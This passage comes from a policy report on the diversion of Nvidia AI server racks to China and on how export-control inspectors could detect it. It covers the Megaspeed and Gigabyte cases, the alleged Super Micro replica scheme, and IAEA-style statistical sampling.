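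BIS publishes a list of warning signs, which it calls red flags, such as a customer who has little or no business background or who declines routine installation or maintenance. A seller who sees a red flag must ask questions, though the flag does not prove that the sale is illegal. Avoiding the answers, which BIS calls "self-blinding", does not protect the seller.

These rules leave a wide gray area between innocent and guilty sellers. If a builder sells to an established distributor and sees no red flags, it has no general duty to find out where each rack ends up. A builder that voluntarily tracks its racks will discover more red flags and take on more legal risk. The ban on self-blinding is supposed to remove the advantage of ignorance, but proving that a company chose not to know something is hard.

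Nvidia denies wrongdoing. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, published as *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was sending them on to China or would do so. But a company that did not think a buyer was diverting chips, or would do so, could still have had "knowledge" in the legal sense if it was aware of a high probability of diversion.

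What Nvidia had been told is therefore important evidence. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show whether it had warned the company. A specific warning about a customer would make it much harder to argue that later sales to that customer were innocent. If the letters contain no such warning, Huang's account becomes more plausible, and the government will have to explain why it said nothing.

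Foreign resellers are liable too, because US export law still applies to the goods after they leave the country. BIS can fine them without another government's help. The Justice Department needs an indictment and then an extradition to arrest somebody. A fine may have little effect on a shell company that has no assets left, and investigators usually need help from the country where it was registered to get its records.

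### Do repeated customer checks make diversion harder?

A long supply chain might offer some protection because each company is supposed to check its buyer. If three companies in a row each had an even chance of recognising a false customer, only one false customer in eight would get past all three.

But each of the three companies checks a different customer. The builder checks the distributor, the distributor checks the reseller, and often only the reseller deals with the firm that wants the rack. The final buyer may therefore get only one check, from the smallest company in the chain, which also has the fewest compliance staff.

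A buyer who is refused can also try another seller. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 resellers offer the same system and each would turn away a suspicious buyer 95% of the time. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all 20 refuse would be 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so a buyer who approached all of them would have a 64% chance of finding a seller. Real refusals would not be independent, because resellers consult the same public records. Still, adding sellers makes screening weaker unless they tell one another about the customers they refuse.

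Something like this reportedly happened with Megaspeed. According to reports that McGuire cites, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but the company kept receiving AI chips from other Nvidia customers. He thinks one of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur is on the Entity List, the US government's list of companies that need special permission to receive American technology. But Aivres can buy AI chips without a licence because the controls do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. Nvidia's decision not to sell would then have had little effect, because its customers could still sell to Megaspeed.

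Many of the checks consist of a signed promise. Gigabyte requires buyers to promise in writing that they will not divert servers, and tells them they may not rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) observes that the seller cannot learn from a signed pledge where a rack goes after it ships. The pledge does have some legal value, because if the buyer breaks it, Gigabyte has grounds to stop supplying that buyer and investigators have a false statement to pursue.

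Ownership checks can do more, and might expose a Chinese parent behind a newly registered Singapore firm. Avellar recommends that sellers use specialised services to search company filings for links between a buyer and restricted entities, and that accredited auditors later confirm that the sellers did so. The US government has no accreditation scheme for such auditors yet. The searches only help before a sale, because a buyer who passes honestly can still resell the racks months later.

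### Installation, support and repair

The difficulty of installing large systems probably discourages small buyers. Few people know how to do it, and a mistake in connecting an NVL72's cooling or power could ruin equipment worth millions of dollars.

Complexity is a weaker obstacle for the companies most likely to want a rack. Inspur makes AI servers in China, and its American affiliate has been a main supplier of Nvidia-based systems to Megaspeed, so at least some Chinese companies have relevant experience. Companies can also hire experienced engineers from other employers, which is much easier than moving a rack across a border.

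Nvidia's stronger argument is that smuggled hardware is not worth buying without Nvidia's service and support, which the company refuses to provide. US law backs that refusal, since companies may not service goods they know were exported illegally. A buyer in China cannot simply send a broken smuggled GPU back under warranty.

Independent repair shops have partly filled the gap. In July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen small Chinese firms were repairing restricted Nvidia chips, mostly H100s and older A100s. One firm in Shenzhen said it repaired up to 500 AI chips a month. Repairs cost roughly 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU.

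At that rate, this one firm would repair up to 6,000 chips a year. If a tenth of GPUs need a repair each year, its customers would have about 60,000 in total. Some of those chips may have entered China legally before the controls, so this isn't a count of smuggled hardware. It does suggest that China had enough unsupported chips to keep a repair business busy.

Prices support the same conclusion. At the $1.1 million the *Financial Times* reported for a DGX B300, a buyer in China pays about $87,500 more per GPU than an American buyer and gets no manufacturer's warranty. That difference is more than 30 times the upper repair price in the Reuters report, although repairing a newer B300 may well cost more.

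Even if the pessimistic case is right and the buyer can repair nothing, about 73% of the GPUs would still be working after three years if a tenth of those remaining failed each year. That would be a bad investment for a company that could buy the same machine from an authorised dealer at the normal price, but many Chinese companies can't. Their alternatives are less powerful Chinese chips, whatever H200s both governments allow in, or rented computing power, which the November rule has made harder to get. Nvidia's argument is persuasive only if one of these alternatives is good enough.

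Lenders in China have also treated restricted hardware as valuable. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, reports that a bank accepted a GB300 rack as collateral for a loan, and that a leasing company owned by a Shanghai government agency lent 90 million yuan to a firm that listed a GB200 server. Reuters found similar financing in Chinese central bank records, backed by up to $270 million of AI equipment. A lender normally accepts collateral it thinks it could sell. These lenders may have misjudged the hardware, but they evidently thought it had some value even without Nvidia support.

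The support argument is stronger for a rack-scale system than for a server. The Reuters report concerns individual GPUs, and a repairer who can fix an H100 may not be able to fix a leaking cooling plate or a faulty switch tray. A failed compute tray also takes four of the 72 GPUs out of use, and the owner of a single diverted rack has no second rack to take parts from. Dependence on parts deters small buyers most, because somebody with 50 diverted racks could strip one for parts to keep the others running.

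Support may be more useful for detecting diversion than for preventing it. If someone in Shanghai asked for help with a rack that the builder's records placed in Malaysia, the builder would have a clear reason to investigate. Independent repair removes that chance of detection, because the shop has no reason to report the serial number to anyone. For the same reason, a buyer in Malaysia who never makes a warranty claim on a large, busy installation is worth checking, though the buyer might just have a good maintenance contractor.

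### Huang's testimony about leaks

In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that at the Senate hearing in December 2026 he said he "regretfully" believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer companies, which combine them with other firms' components and sell the machines to data centres or clouds. The News International's *Nvidia chips may be smuggled, says Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes him calling this supply chain "complicated and vast", with "sources of leakages" along the way. He did not say who was to blame for the leakages.

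Huang went further in his written statement, telling the committee he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government must work together. This nearly contradicts the idea that a complicated supply chain protects the hardware, and the evidence from resale supports Huang's view. Nvidia can't inspect a reseller's books or see other companies' US export filings. When it did refuse a customer, other sellers reportedly kept supplying that customer.

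Nvidia can still act against diversion despite the vast number of resellers, because it supplies every chip and a fairly small group of builders assembles the systems. It could require builders, as a condition of supply, to report the serial numbers and final customer for each rack, and it could tell them which customers it has refused. Neither step would stop a determined smuggler further down the chain, but together they would give investigators most of the list they now have to reconstruct.

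Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made a similar complaint about tracking to the *Financial Times*, as Morales reports for Tom's Hardware. He pointed out that Amazon can locate a package at any moment, and saw no reason for AI hardware to have "a less sophisticated chain-of-custody system than a pair of sneakers". The comparison is fair up to the point of delivery, and parcel tracking would fix that easier half of the problem. But Amazon does not know where the shoes are a year later, and a rack that reaches Malaysia with every scan in order could be in China by then.

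Critics of Nvidia also dispute that the important warning signs lay deep in the supply chain. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, reported in October that US officials had highlighted gaps in the company's due diligence. McGuire makes the most detailed case, using *New York Times* reporting on how Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023. Four days earlier, Megaspeed's ownership had moved from a holding company controlled by its founder, Alice Huang (no relation to Nvidia's chief executive), to a new Singapore company. Three weeks before that transfer, the Commerce Department had barred unlicensed sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world.

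Megaspeed then had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It still won a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba and obtained billions of dollars in financing, which it used to buy chips. On paper it was a Singapore company, so its suppliers needed no licence.

Each of these facts has a possible innocent explanation. New cloud firms often have little money of their own, Singapore is an ordinary place to register one, and a Chinese customer could lawfully rent computing power at the time. A pattern is also easier to see after an investigation has begun. But BIS lists a lack of business background as a red flag, and the change of ownership so soon after the new rule should have prompted questions. It is still unknown whether it did, and what answers Nvidia received. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Jensen Huang told senators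 that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

The length of the supply chain is a poor excuse in this case, because Nvidia itself certified Megaspeed. It is a much better excuse when Nvidia sells chips to a builder and the builder sells a finished rack to a company that Nvidia may never have heard of. McGuire thinks the hearings revealed "a massive compliance failure" at Nvidia and showed the risks of leaving enforcement to private companies. By the time Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board had set up an export control committee. These changes are sensible, but a compliance officer will still have a limited view of resales unless the builders agree to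 share their records.

### The GB300 rack in Shanghai

The best public example of a trace through this supply chain began with a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank to a company called Shanghai Shuoyao, which pledged a GB300 NVL72 as collateral. In November 2026 the bank submitted filings about the loan to Chinese regulators. The filings included a serial number and gave the rack's location as a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang.

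Stan recounts that Bloomberg's reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte at first declined to identify the original buyer. On 30 November it said it had matched the serial numbers to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The company said that the equipment should not have been in Shanghai and that it did not know how the rack had got there.

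Gigabyte also described the rack as a sample it had exported under the necessary licence, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). It has not published the licence, and it is unclear which government issued it. The United States did not generally require a licence for Malaysia in late 2025, so Gigabyte may have meant a Taiwanese export permit. Such a permit would be legitimate, but it would not show that BIS had reviewed the customer.

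The trace connects a bank's loan filing, a warranty entry and a builder's shipping record. Different parties made these records for different purposes, so a simple clerical error is unlikely. Gigabyte also had strong reason to dispute the number, but it confirmed the sale. Together the records are good evidence that a rack Gigabyte sold to Malaysia ended up in Shanghai.

They are not conclusive. Nobody outside the site has published an inspection of the rack, and a borrower could in principle use a real serial number to pledge a machine it does not have. The size of the loan is also a reason for some caution. Nine DGX B300 servers, which hold 72 GPUs in total, would cost about $10 million at the Chinese price, and banks usually lend less than the value of their collateral. Either Shuoyao pledged other assets too, or a complete rack sells for considerably more than nine servers, or the bank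 accepted a generous valuation.

A visit to the Malaysian customer would resolve much of this doubt. If the rack is still there, the Shanghai filing is false. If it is gone, the customer should be able to produce an invoice, a bill of lading or a receiving log from whoever took it. But Gigabyte has not named the customer, and it said on 30 November that neither American officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it.

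Even if the rack is in Shanghai, the serial number does not show who moved it. The Malaysian customer may have sent it to China, or sold it in good faith to someone who did. No public evidence connects that customer with Megaspeed. Bloomberg has said it has no evidence that Megaspeed shipped Nvidia equipment to the Shanghai site. Shuoyao says its ties with Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

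The loan filing also supports only a claim about the rack. Showing that 72 particular Blackwell GPUs are in China requires both the builder's record and a check of the chips themselves.

The rack, however, made the trace possible. A complete system is expensive enough to pledge for a loan, so the lender had a reason to record its serial number. A lender would be unlikely to list 72 separate GPU identifiers. If someone had removed the compute trays in Malaysia and installed them in another cabinet, a search for the original cabinet's serial number would not have found them.

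The discovery also came late. The rack left Gigabyte around the end of 2025 and surfaced in November 2026, so someone may have been using it in China for most of a year. It surfaced because a borrower needed money and a lender filed the paperwork, and a company that paid cash would have left no such record.

Gigabyte says it will use a new system to check its customers' origins and shareholders, and will stop supplying the Malaysian buyer if it finds a breach of their agreement. It believes it sent the same buyer more small shipments after the one Bloomberg traced. It should have the serial numbers of those machines too, and an investigator could start by asking to see them.

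## How many systems to check

An inspector with a list of 7,200 GPUs is unlikely to have time to open every tray and test every chip. Testing a sample takes far less work, and if the inspector chooses the sample at random, they can calculate the detection probability, which is the chance of finding at least one missing or substituted item if a given number are missing or substituted.

### The formula

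Suppose a list has N items, d of them are missing, and the inspector looks for n of them. The inspection fails if all the missing items are among the N − n that nobody looks for. The chance that the first missing item is among those is (N − n)/N. For the second it is (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for all d. The product of these fractions equals C(N − d, n)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. So:

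detection probability = 1 − C(N − d, n)/C(N, n)

A verifier usually starts from β, the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and wants to know n. Each of the d fractions has the form 1 − n/(N − i), where i runs from 0 to d − 1. The average value of i is (d − 1)/2, and using that average in every fraction gives β ≈ (1 − n/(N − (d − 1)/2))^d. Rearranged, this is:

n ≈ (N − (d − 1)/2)(1 − β^(1/d))

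Nuclear inspectors have used this calculation for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting uranium or plutonium from civilian plants. Its statistical manual, IAEA (1982), gives both the exact equation and this approximation. It also gives a simpler version, N(1 − β^(1/d)), which the IAEA's safeguards glossary lists as its basic formula. The simpler version slightly overstates how many items inspectors need to check. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that an exact calculation saves at most three items in any case relevant to nuclear safeguards.

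The IAEA's usual targets for detection probability are 20%, 50% and 90%, depending on the material. The example below uses 95%.

### One rack's worth of GPUs, removed in different ways

Suppose a facility declares 100 GB200 NVL72 racks, containing 1,800 compute trays and 7,200 GPUs, but 72 of the GPUs are missing.

If the missing GPUs left as one complete rack, N is 100 and d is 1, so the inspector has to look for 95 racks. If the inspector draws individual GPUs from the registry instead, N is 7,200 and d is 72, and the formula gives 7,164.5 × 0.04075, or about 292 GPUs. That is 4% of the list, but those GPUs would be spread over about 95 racks, so the inspector would visit just as many racks, and counting all 100 would be easier.

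Now suppose the same 72 GPUs left as 18 trays, one from each of 18 racks. A count of racks would miss this. If the inspector draws trays from the list, N is 1,800 and d is 18, and the sample is 1,791.5 × 0.1533, or about 275 trays. The inspector could also choose racks at random and examine everything inside them. Since 18 of the 100 racks have lost a tray, 14 complete examinations are enough. (The approximation gives 14.03, but the exact formula gives 14 racks a 95.02% chance of success.)

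The table shows the sample needed for 95% detection, assuming that each check recognises whatever is missing.

| How the 72 GPUs left | Racks examined completely | Trays drawn from the list | GPUs drawn from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete rack | 95 | 275 | 292 |
| Nine trays from each of two racks | 78 | 275 | 292 |
| One tray from each of 18 racks | 14 | 275 | 292 |
| One board from each of 36 racks | 7 | 143 | 292 |

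The last column is the same in every row because 72 of the 7,200 GPUs are always missing. The number of racks to check varies widely because examining complete racks works well when the missing GPUs are spread across many racks and badly when they are concentrated in a few. If one whole rack is missing, an inspector who examines 14 of the 100 racks has only a 14% chance of choosing it.

The right unit therefore depends on how hardware might leave. The inspector should count every cabinet and tray front, and use sampling to detect losses that a count can't reveal, such as a dummy tray or missing boards. Nuclear inspectors work in a similar way. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017) gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, where diverting enough uranium to matter would mean replacing 15 of them with dummies. For a 50% chance of detection, inspectors count all 100 but measure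 only five.

Software can make it much faster to examine every tray in a rack. Fourteen racks hold 252 trays, nearly as many as the 275 in the tray sample, and opening them all would be slow. If software can list the GPUs in each tray, the inspector can read the lists for a whole rack in little more time than it takes to find and open one tray.

But this saving depends on trustworthy identities. Detection requires both selecting a defective item and recognising it as defective, and the IAEA treats these as separate probabilities. If an inspector recognised a substituted GPU only half the time, 292 checks would give a 77% chance of detection. Doubling the sample would make up the difference if each substitution had an independent chance of passing, but no increase in sample size would help if every substitute passed the same weak test.

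Prosecutors in the Super Micro case, in which a co-founder has pleaded not guilty, allege that conspirators showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector could read every sticker in such a building and find nothing wrong. Avellar suggests using serial numbers as a quick screen and confirming them with a cryptographic identity check on a chip that is switched on. If it is practical to run that check on all 7,200 GPUs, the inspector can check every identity and sample racks only to confirm that the replies come from the hardware in the room.

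### How large a loss matters

Calculating n requires choosing d first. For nuclear material, the IAEA bases this choice on the approximate amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. AI chips have no agreed equivalent.

The number of checks needed depends heavily on whether the goal is to detect a fixed number of missing GPUs or a fixed share of them. Detecting a loss of 72 GPUs takes 292 checks at a site with 7,200, but about 40,750 in a worldwide stock of a million. If a tenth of the GPUs are missing, 29 checks are enough at either scale.

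CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) sets the threshold at 10,000 diverted chips out of an exported stock of a million. A diversion of that size has a 90% chance of being detected by 229 random checks, and about 460 checks a year would give the same chance in any six-month period. One reason to accept a high threshold, given in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), is that a data centre for training the most advanced models needs so many chips that random audits would probably expose the diversion. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop one very large cluster, but a high threshold offers much less protection against ordinary smuggling. Someone who diverted 1,000 chips, or about 14 racks' worth, would have only a 20% chance of being caught by 229 checks.

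A diverter might also try to stay below the threshold by taking a little from each of several sites. The IAEA manual shows that this doesn't help if inspectors sample every site as though the whole loss might be there. Suppose 36 GPUs are missing from each of two 7,200-GPU sites. Inspectors who check 292 GPUs at one site have about a 78% chance of detecting the loss there. If they check 292 at each site, their chance of detecting at least one of the losses is still 95%, but this takes 584 checks in total.

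Large-scale diversion at a single company is much easier to find. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) describes a possible scheme in which a real cloud company acts as a front, sends about 80% of its GPUs to China and keeps the rest for appearances. If an inspector asked to see two GPUs chosen at random from that company's purchases, there would be a 96% chance that at least one was missing. The difficulty is knowing which company to visit and having an accurate list of its purchases.

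### Why the sample must come from the registry

Under the IAEA manual, inspectors choose items from the facility's list and then locate them. If chip inspectors instead chose from the machines the host presented, they would have no chance of detecting missing hardware, even if they tested every machine. A GPU diverted from Johor to Shanghai would not be among the machines presented in Johor.

The owner's list isn't good enough either, since an owner who has diverted ten racks can leave them off it. Shavit (2023) faces the same problem in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes random chip inspections to verify compliance with rules on AI training. He proposes monitoring the supply chain so that owners cannot understate how many chips they have. For export controls, Grunewald and Aird propose that everyone who exports or resells AI chips report the serial numbers, models,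 end user and intended facility to BIS.

Even then, a 95% detection probability applies only to chips in the registry. If a reseller never reports ten racks, the random sample can't include them. Grunewald and Aird recognise that sellers may omit or misreport sales, but argue that random inspections would give them a reason to be accurate. This should work better for false entries than for omissions, because an inspector sent to a wrong address will discover the error, but no inspector is sent to find an unlisted chip. A verifier could test for omissions by drawing serial numbers from Nvidia's production records and checking that each exported chip appears in the registry. Inspectors could also look up a few of the machines on site in the registry, which might expose undeclared or borrowed hardware.

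The owner should learn which items the inspector has selected as late as possible. In the example with 18 missing trays, only two or three of the 14 selected racks would be missing a tray on average. An owner who knew the selection a week ahead could fill those gaps with trays from the other 86 racks. The IAEA calls the same trick between sites "borrowing" and counters it by inspecting at short notice on random dates or by visiting two facilities at about the same time. For the same reason, random return requests require an owner to send in particular chips within a day or two.

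### Honest errors and repairs

Suppose nothing has left the facility, but 72 of its 7,200 registry entries (1%) are wrong because of typing mistakes or unrecorded moves. As with the missing rack, a sample of 292 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An honest company with a few errors in its registry would therefore fail almost every inspection.

Repairs add to the problem. A study that Avellar cites followed 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre and found that the operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the 7,200-GPU facility would replace about 32 a year. If nobody updated the registry for a year, a sample of 292 would have a 73% chance of including a GPU that had been removed for repair. The figure could be higher for a GB200 rack, whose GPUs come out in pairs.

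CNAS proposes that owners report chips they resell, destroy or lose. The registry also needs to record each repair, including the date and the identities of the old and new parts. Without those records, real losses would be hard to distinguish from clerical errors, and inspectors might get used to accepting "it was replaced" as an explanation.

The IAEA manual counts a single defect as detection, but not as proof of diversion. It describes several responses, including checking every item, letting the facility correct its records before another visit, and estimating the size of the discrepancy. Such an estimate is useful for GPUs. If three of the 292 sampled GPUs were still missing after the inspector had checked the repair records, the best estimate for the whole site would be about 74 missing, with a plausible range of roughly 15 to 215. Because that range is wide, the sensible next step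 would be a larger sample or a complete check.

### Random and risk-weighted selection

Everything so far assumes that each item has the same chance of selection. But inspectors often have good reasons, such as BIS's red flags, to examine some companies more closely.

If an inspector has ten sites of equal size and enough money for four visits a year, choosing at random gives each site a 40% chance of a visit. If two sites look suspicious, the inspector could instead visit both every year and choose the other two visits at random, which gives each of the remaining eight a 25% chance. If only one site is diverting chips, this weighted plan is more likely to reach it when there is more than a 20% chance that it is one of the two suspects. That chance would be exactly 20% if the warning signs meant nothing, so even mildly informative signs make weighting worthwhile.

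The calculation changes if diverters know what inspectors regard as suspicious, because they can then use a company that looks respectable. CNAS suggests checking trusted cloud providers less often, but Megaspeed, as a certified Nvidia partner, might well have qualified as trusted before the 2025 audit. CNAS also suggests exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips while they remain a small part of the market. That would save effort, but one of the smuggling routes that Grunewald and Aird consider most plausible uses many shell companies that each place small orders. Giving small orders a low chance of inspection would deter this more than exempting them.

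Weighting by size is easier to defend. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if larger sites receive more visits. These inspections are site visits, so they are not directly comparable with the 229 chip checks in the CNAS calculation. The estimate may be optimistic for chips taken from inside machines, because inspectors would count the servers and examine only a few closely. Even at this rate, inspectors would need to make 840 visits a year per million chips. BIS makes about 1,500 checks a year for all controlled goods, so Grunewald proposes that importers pay accredited private auditors to do the inspections.

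Purely random checks are less efficient at catching likely offenders than checks on suspicious buyers, but they are a better way to measure how much diversion there is. If 300 chips drawn at random from the whole registry were all in place, a verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of registered chips were missing. The verifier could infer little about other buyers from 300 successful checks on suspicious ones. Estimates of smuggling now lack a measured basis, and even a few hundred random checks a year would provide one.

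An inspectorate can choose some sites at random and use its remaining visits for the highest-risk sites. It should record each site's chance of selection so that a statistician can correct for the extra attention to suspicious sites. This correction works only if every site had some chance of being selected.

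## Inspecting a site in person, by video and by recalling hardware

After choosing a site and drawing a sample, an inspector has to find the machines and decide whether they are genuine. Avellar sets out a procedure for doing this in person, which either BIS or an accredited private auditor could follow, with or without warning the host. How much the inspector can establish depends on whether the hardware is an installed rack, a stand-alone server or boxed stock in a warehouse.

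### An inspection in order

The company first sends the export licence, the end-use statement, an inventory with serial numbers, shipping and receiving logs, and a map of the racks. For an installed rack, the map gives a fixed position, and the inspector can work out how much power and cooling the room should have. For a stand-alone server, the map should give the cabinet and shelf, since staff can move a server in an afternoon. Boxed stock has no position on a rack map, so the inspector needs the warehouse's stock list and proof of where the equipment will go next, such as a lease on data-centre space. The inspector should confirm the lease with the landlord, because the company could have forged it.

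Even an incomplete list can be useful. In Avellar's example, an inspector knows only that a company should have a very large number of chips. If the building could not hold that many, there is probably a violation.

The company also names everyone who will accompany the inspectors, and the inspectors check those people's credentials on arrival. This won't expose an impostor the company named in advance, so it is worth phoning the person's employer on a number the company did not supply. Inspectors can also test a host at a working data centre, where an engineer who runs the machines can log in to one on request or explain why another is off. Warehouse staff may know only that some boxes arrived. If the company rents its data centre space, the building's operator is a separate witness.

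Next, the inspector counts the hardware. In a data hall, this means counting cabinets and tray fronts, or whole servers if they are stand-alone. The inspector also has to check each server's model, because a server without GPUs can look similar from the front. Boxed hardware is harder to count because the boxes may be stacked several deep, and counting them doesn't confirm what is inside. The inspector should pick some boxes at random and ask the staff to bring them down and open them. If the company uses several warehouses, inspectors should count the boxes at all of them on the same day or mark the boxes they have counted, so that nobody can present the same ones twice.

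Inspectors then read the serial numbers of a random sample and compare them with the inventory. A rack's cabinet number is visible from outside, but inspectors usually need software to read the serial numbers of its GPUs. A server has a maker's label on its case. Boxed equipment has one label on the carton and another on the machine, so inspectors have to open the carton to check that they match. Stickers can be moved from one machine to another, and Avellar advises inspectors to examine them for tampering. A better check is to compare the sticker with the serial number stored in the server's management controller, which usually runs on standby power and can be read without starting the GPUs.

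The inspector should also confirm that the equipment works, which is easiest with an installed rack because it already has power and coolant. The inspector could choose a rack and ask the operator to shut it down. The rack's power reading, preferably on the inspector's own meter, should fall by up to about 120 kilowatts, and 72 GPUs should disappear from the operator's list until the rack restarts. The owner loses some computing time, but the test links the software entries to a particular cabinet. With a stand-alone server, the same test accounts for eight GPUs.

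An inspector can also test a boxed server, because it has its own power supplies and fans. If the warehouse lacks a suitable electrical supply, someone can take a few servers to a nearby data centre. A boxed NVL72 can't run in an ordinary warehouse, so the inspector has to come back after installation to find out whether it works.

During the visit, inspectors take photographs that record the time and location, along with screenshots of the inventory. A photograph of an installed rack should include the racks next to it, so that the next inspector can see whether anything has moved. A photograph of boxed stock should show both the carton's label and the machine inside.

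Avellar's final report lists how many chips the inspectors verified, their serial numbers, any discrepancies and the company's explanations. It should also give separate totals for hardware that was running, installed but switched off, and in boxes. Otherwise, "verified" could mean anything from authenticating a chip to reading the sticker on its carton.

### The Super Micro case

Prosecutors in New York allege that a group of smugglers built fake servers to prepare for this kind of inspection. In March 2026 the prosecutors charged three people: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment.

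It alleges that the defendants had a Southeast Asian company, identified as Company-1, order about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025. Many of the servers went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics company allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds. They also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

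The defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 claimed to store its servers, to satisfy the auditors after the real servers had gone to China.

In this case, Super Micro's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors allege that the auditors were looking at replicas and that one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. If the count referred to eight-GPU servers, the real machines would have held 16,856 GPUs, about as many as 234 NVL72 racks.

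The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection in December 2025. Shortly beforehand, according to the indictment, Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas at a warehouse. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, then putting the replicas into Super Micro's boxes. EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December and reports that Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether it succeeded. Prosecutors filed the indictment three months later.

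Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to smuggle goods and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He is under home detention and has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large, and prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan.

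Super Micro is not a defendant, as the company noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Its chief executive has said that the defendants deceived the company too, and its independent directors have opened an investigation. International Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang Said 'Diversion Is Not Acceptable.'* (2026) reported on 8 December that the Justice Department had added allegations about Megaspeed to the case. Megaspeed has denied smuggling.

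Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the smuggling and the obstruction took place. It doesn't settle what Liaw or Chang knew, and no court has yet tested the evidence against either of them.

The count of 2,107 is unrelated to a second case involving Super Micro employees. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers with B300 GPUs. They say 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, and the other 56 never left Taiwan, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*. Super Micro says the arrests of two former employees resulted from its cooperation with the authorities.

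### Which checks would have exposed the replicas

The auditors could have discovered the replicas by trying to switch on a few servers. Even if only half of the 2,107 machines had been fake, five chosen at random would have had a 97% chance of including at least one fake. The auditors would have had to choose the servers themselves, because a careful host could keep a few working ones for demonstrations.

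If the auditors could not run the servers, they could have tried to read the serial number from a management controller. This would have failed on a replica with no working electronics. Opening the case might also have exposed a replica, depending on how much of the inside its makers had copied.

Reading the stickers would have been much less useful, since the alleged preparations largely involved putting convincing stickers on the machines. An inspector might have noticed that the stickers had been moved, depending on the inspector's skill and the skill of whoever moved them. A better count would not have helped, because the figure of 2,107 may already have been an accurate count of objects that looked like servers.

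Records from a landlord or power company could also have shown whether Company-1 had anywhere to run the servers, since Grunewald estimates that $2.5 billion worth would need over 100 megawatts. The idle servers should have prompted questions too. At a guess of $250,000 each, 2,107 servers are worth more than $500 million, and a company that has paid that much for fast-ageing equipment normally wants to use it. But construction delays can leave real hardware in a warehouse for months, so idle stock is only a reason to investigate further.

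Checking who the hosts were would have been worthwhile in December, because if Sun did pose as a law firm's assistant, one call to the firm might have exposed him. An unannounced visit would also have made it harder to prepare the labels, but that alone might not have been enough, since the replicas had allegedly existed since at least August.

The same trick might work with an NVL72 in a warehouse. Someone could fill a cabinet with dummy trays, and an inspector who couldn't supply coolant would have no way to run it. In a working data centre, a dummy rack would fail the shutdown test, because shutting it down wouldn't remove any GPUs from the list or reduce the metered load. An installed rack is therefore considerably harder to fake than a boxed server, but a crated rack may be easier to fake than either.

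### Inspecting by video

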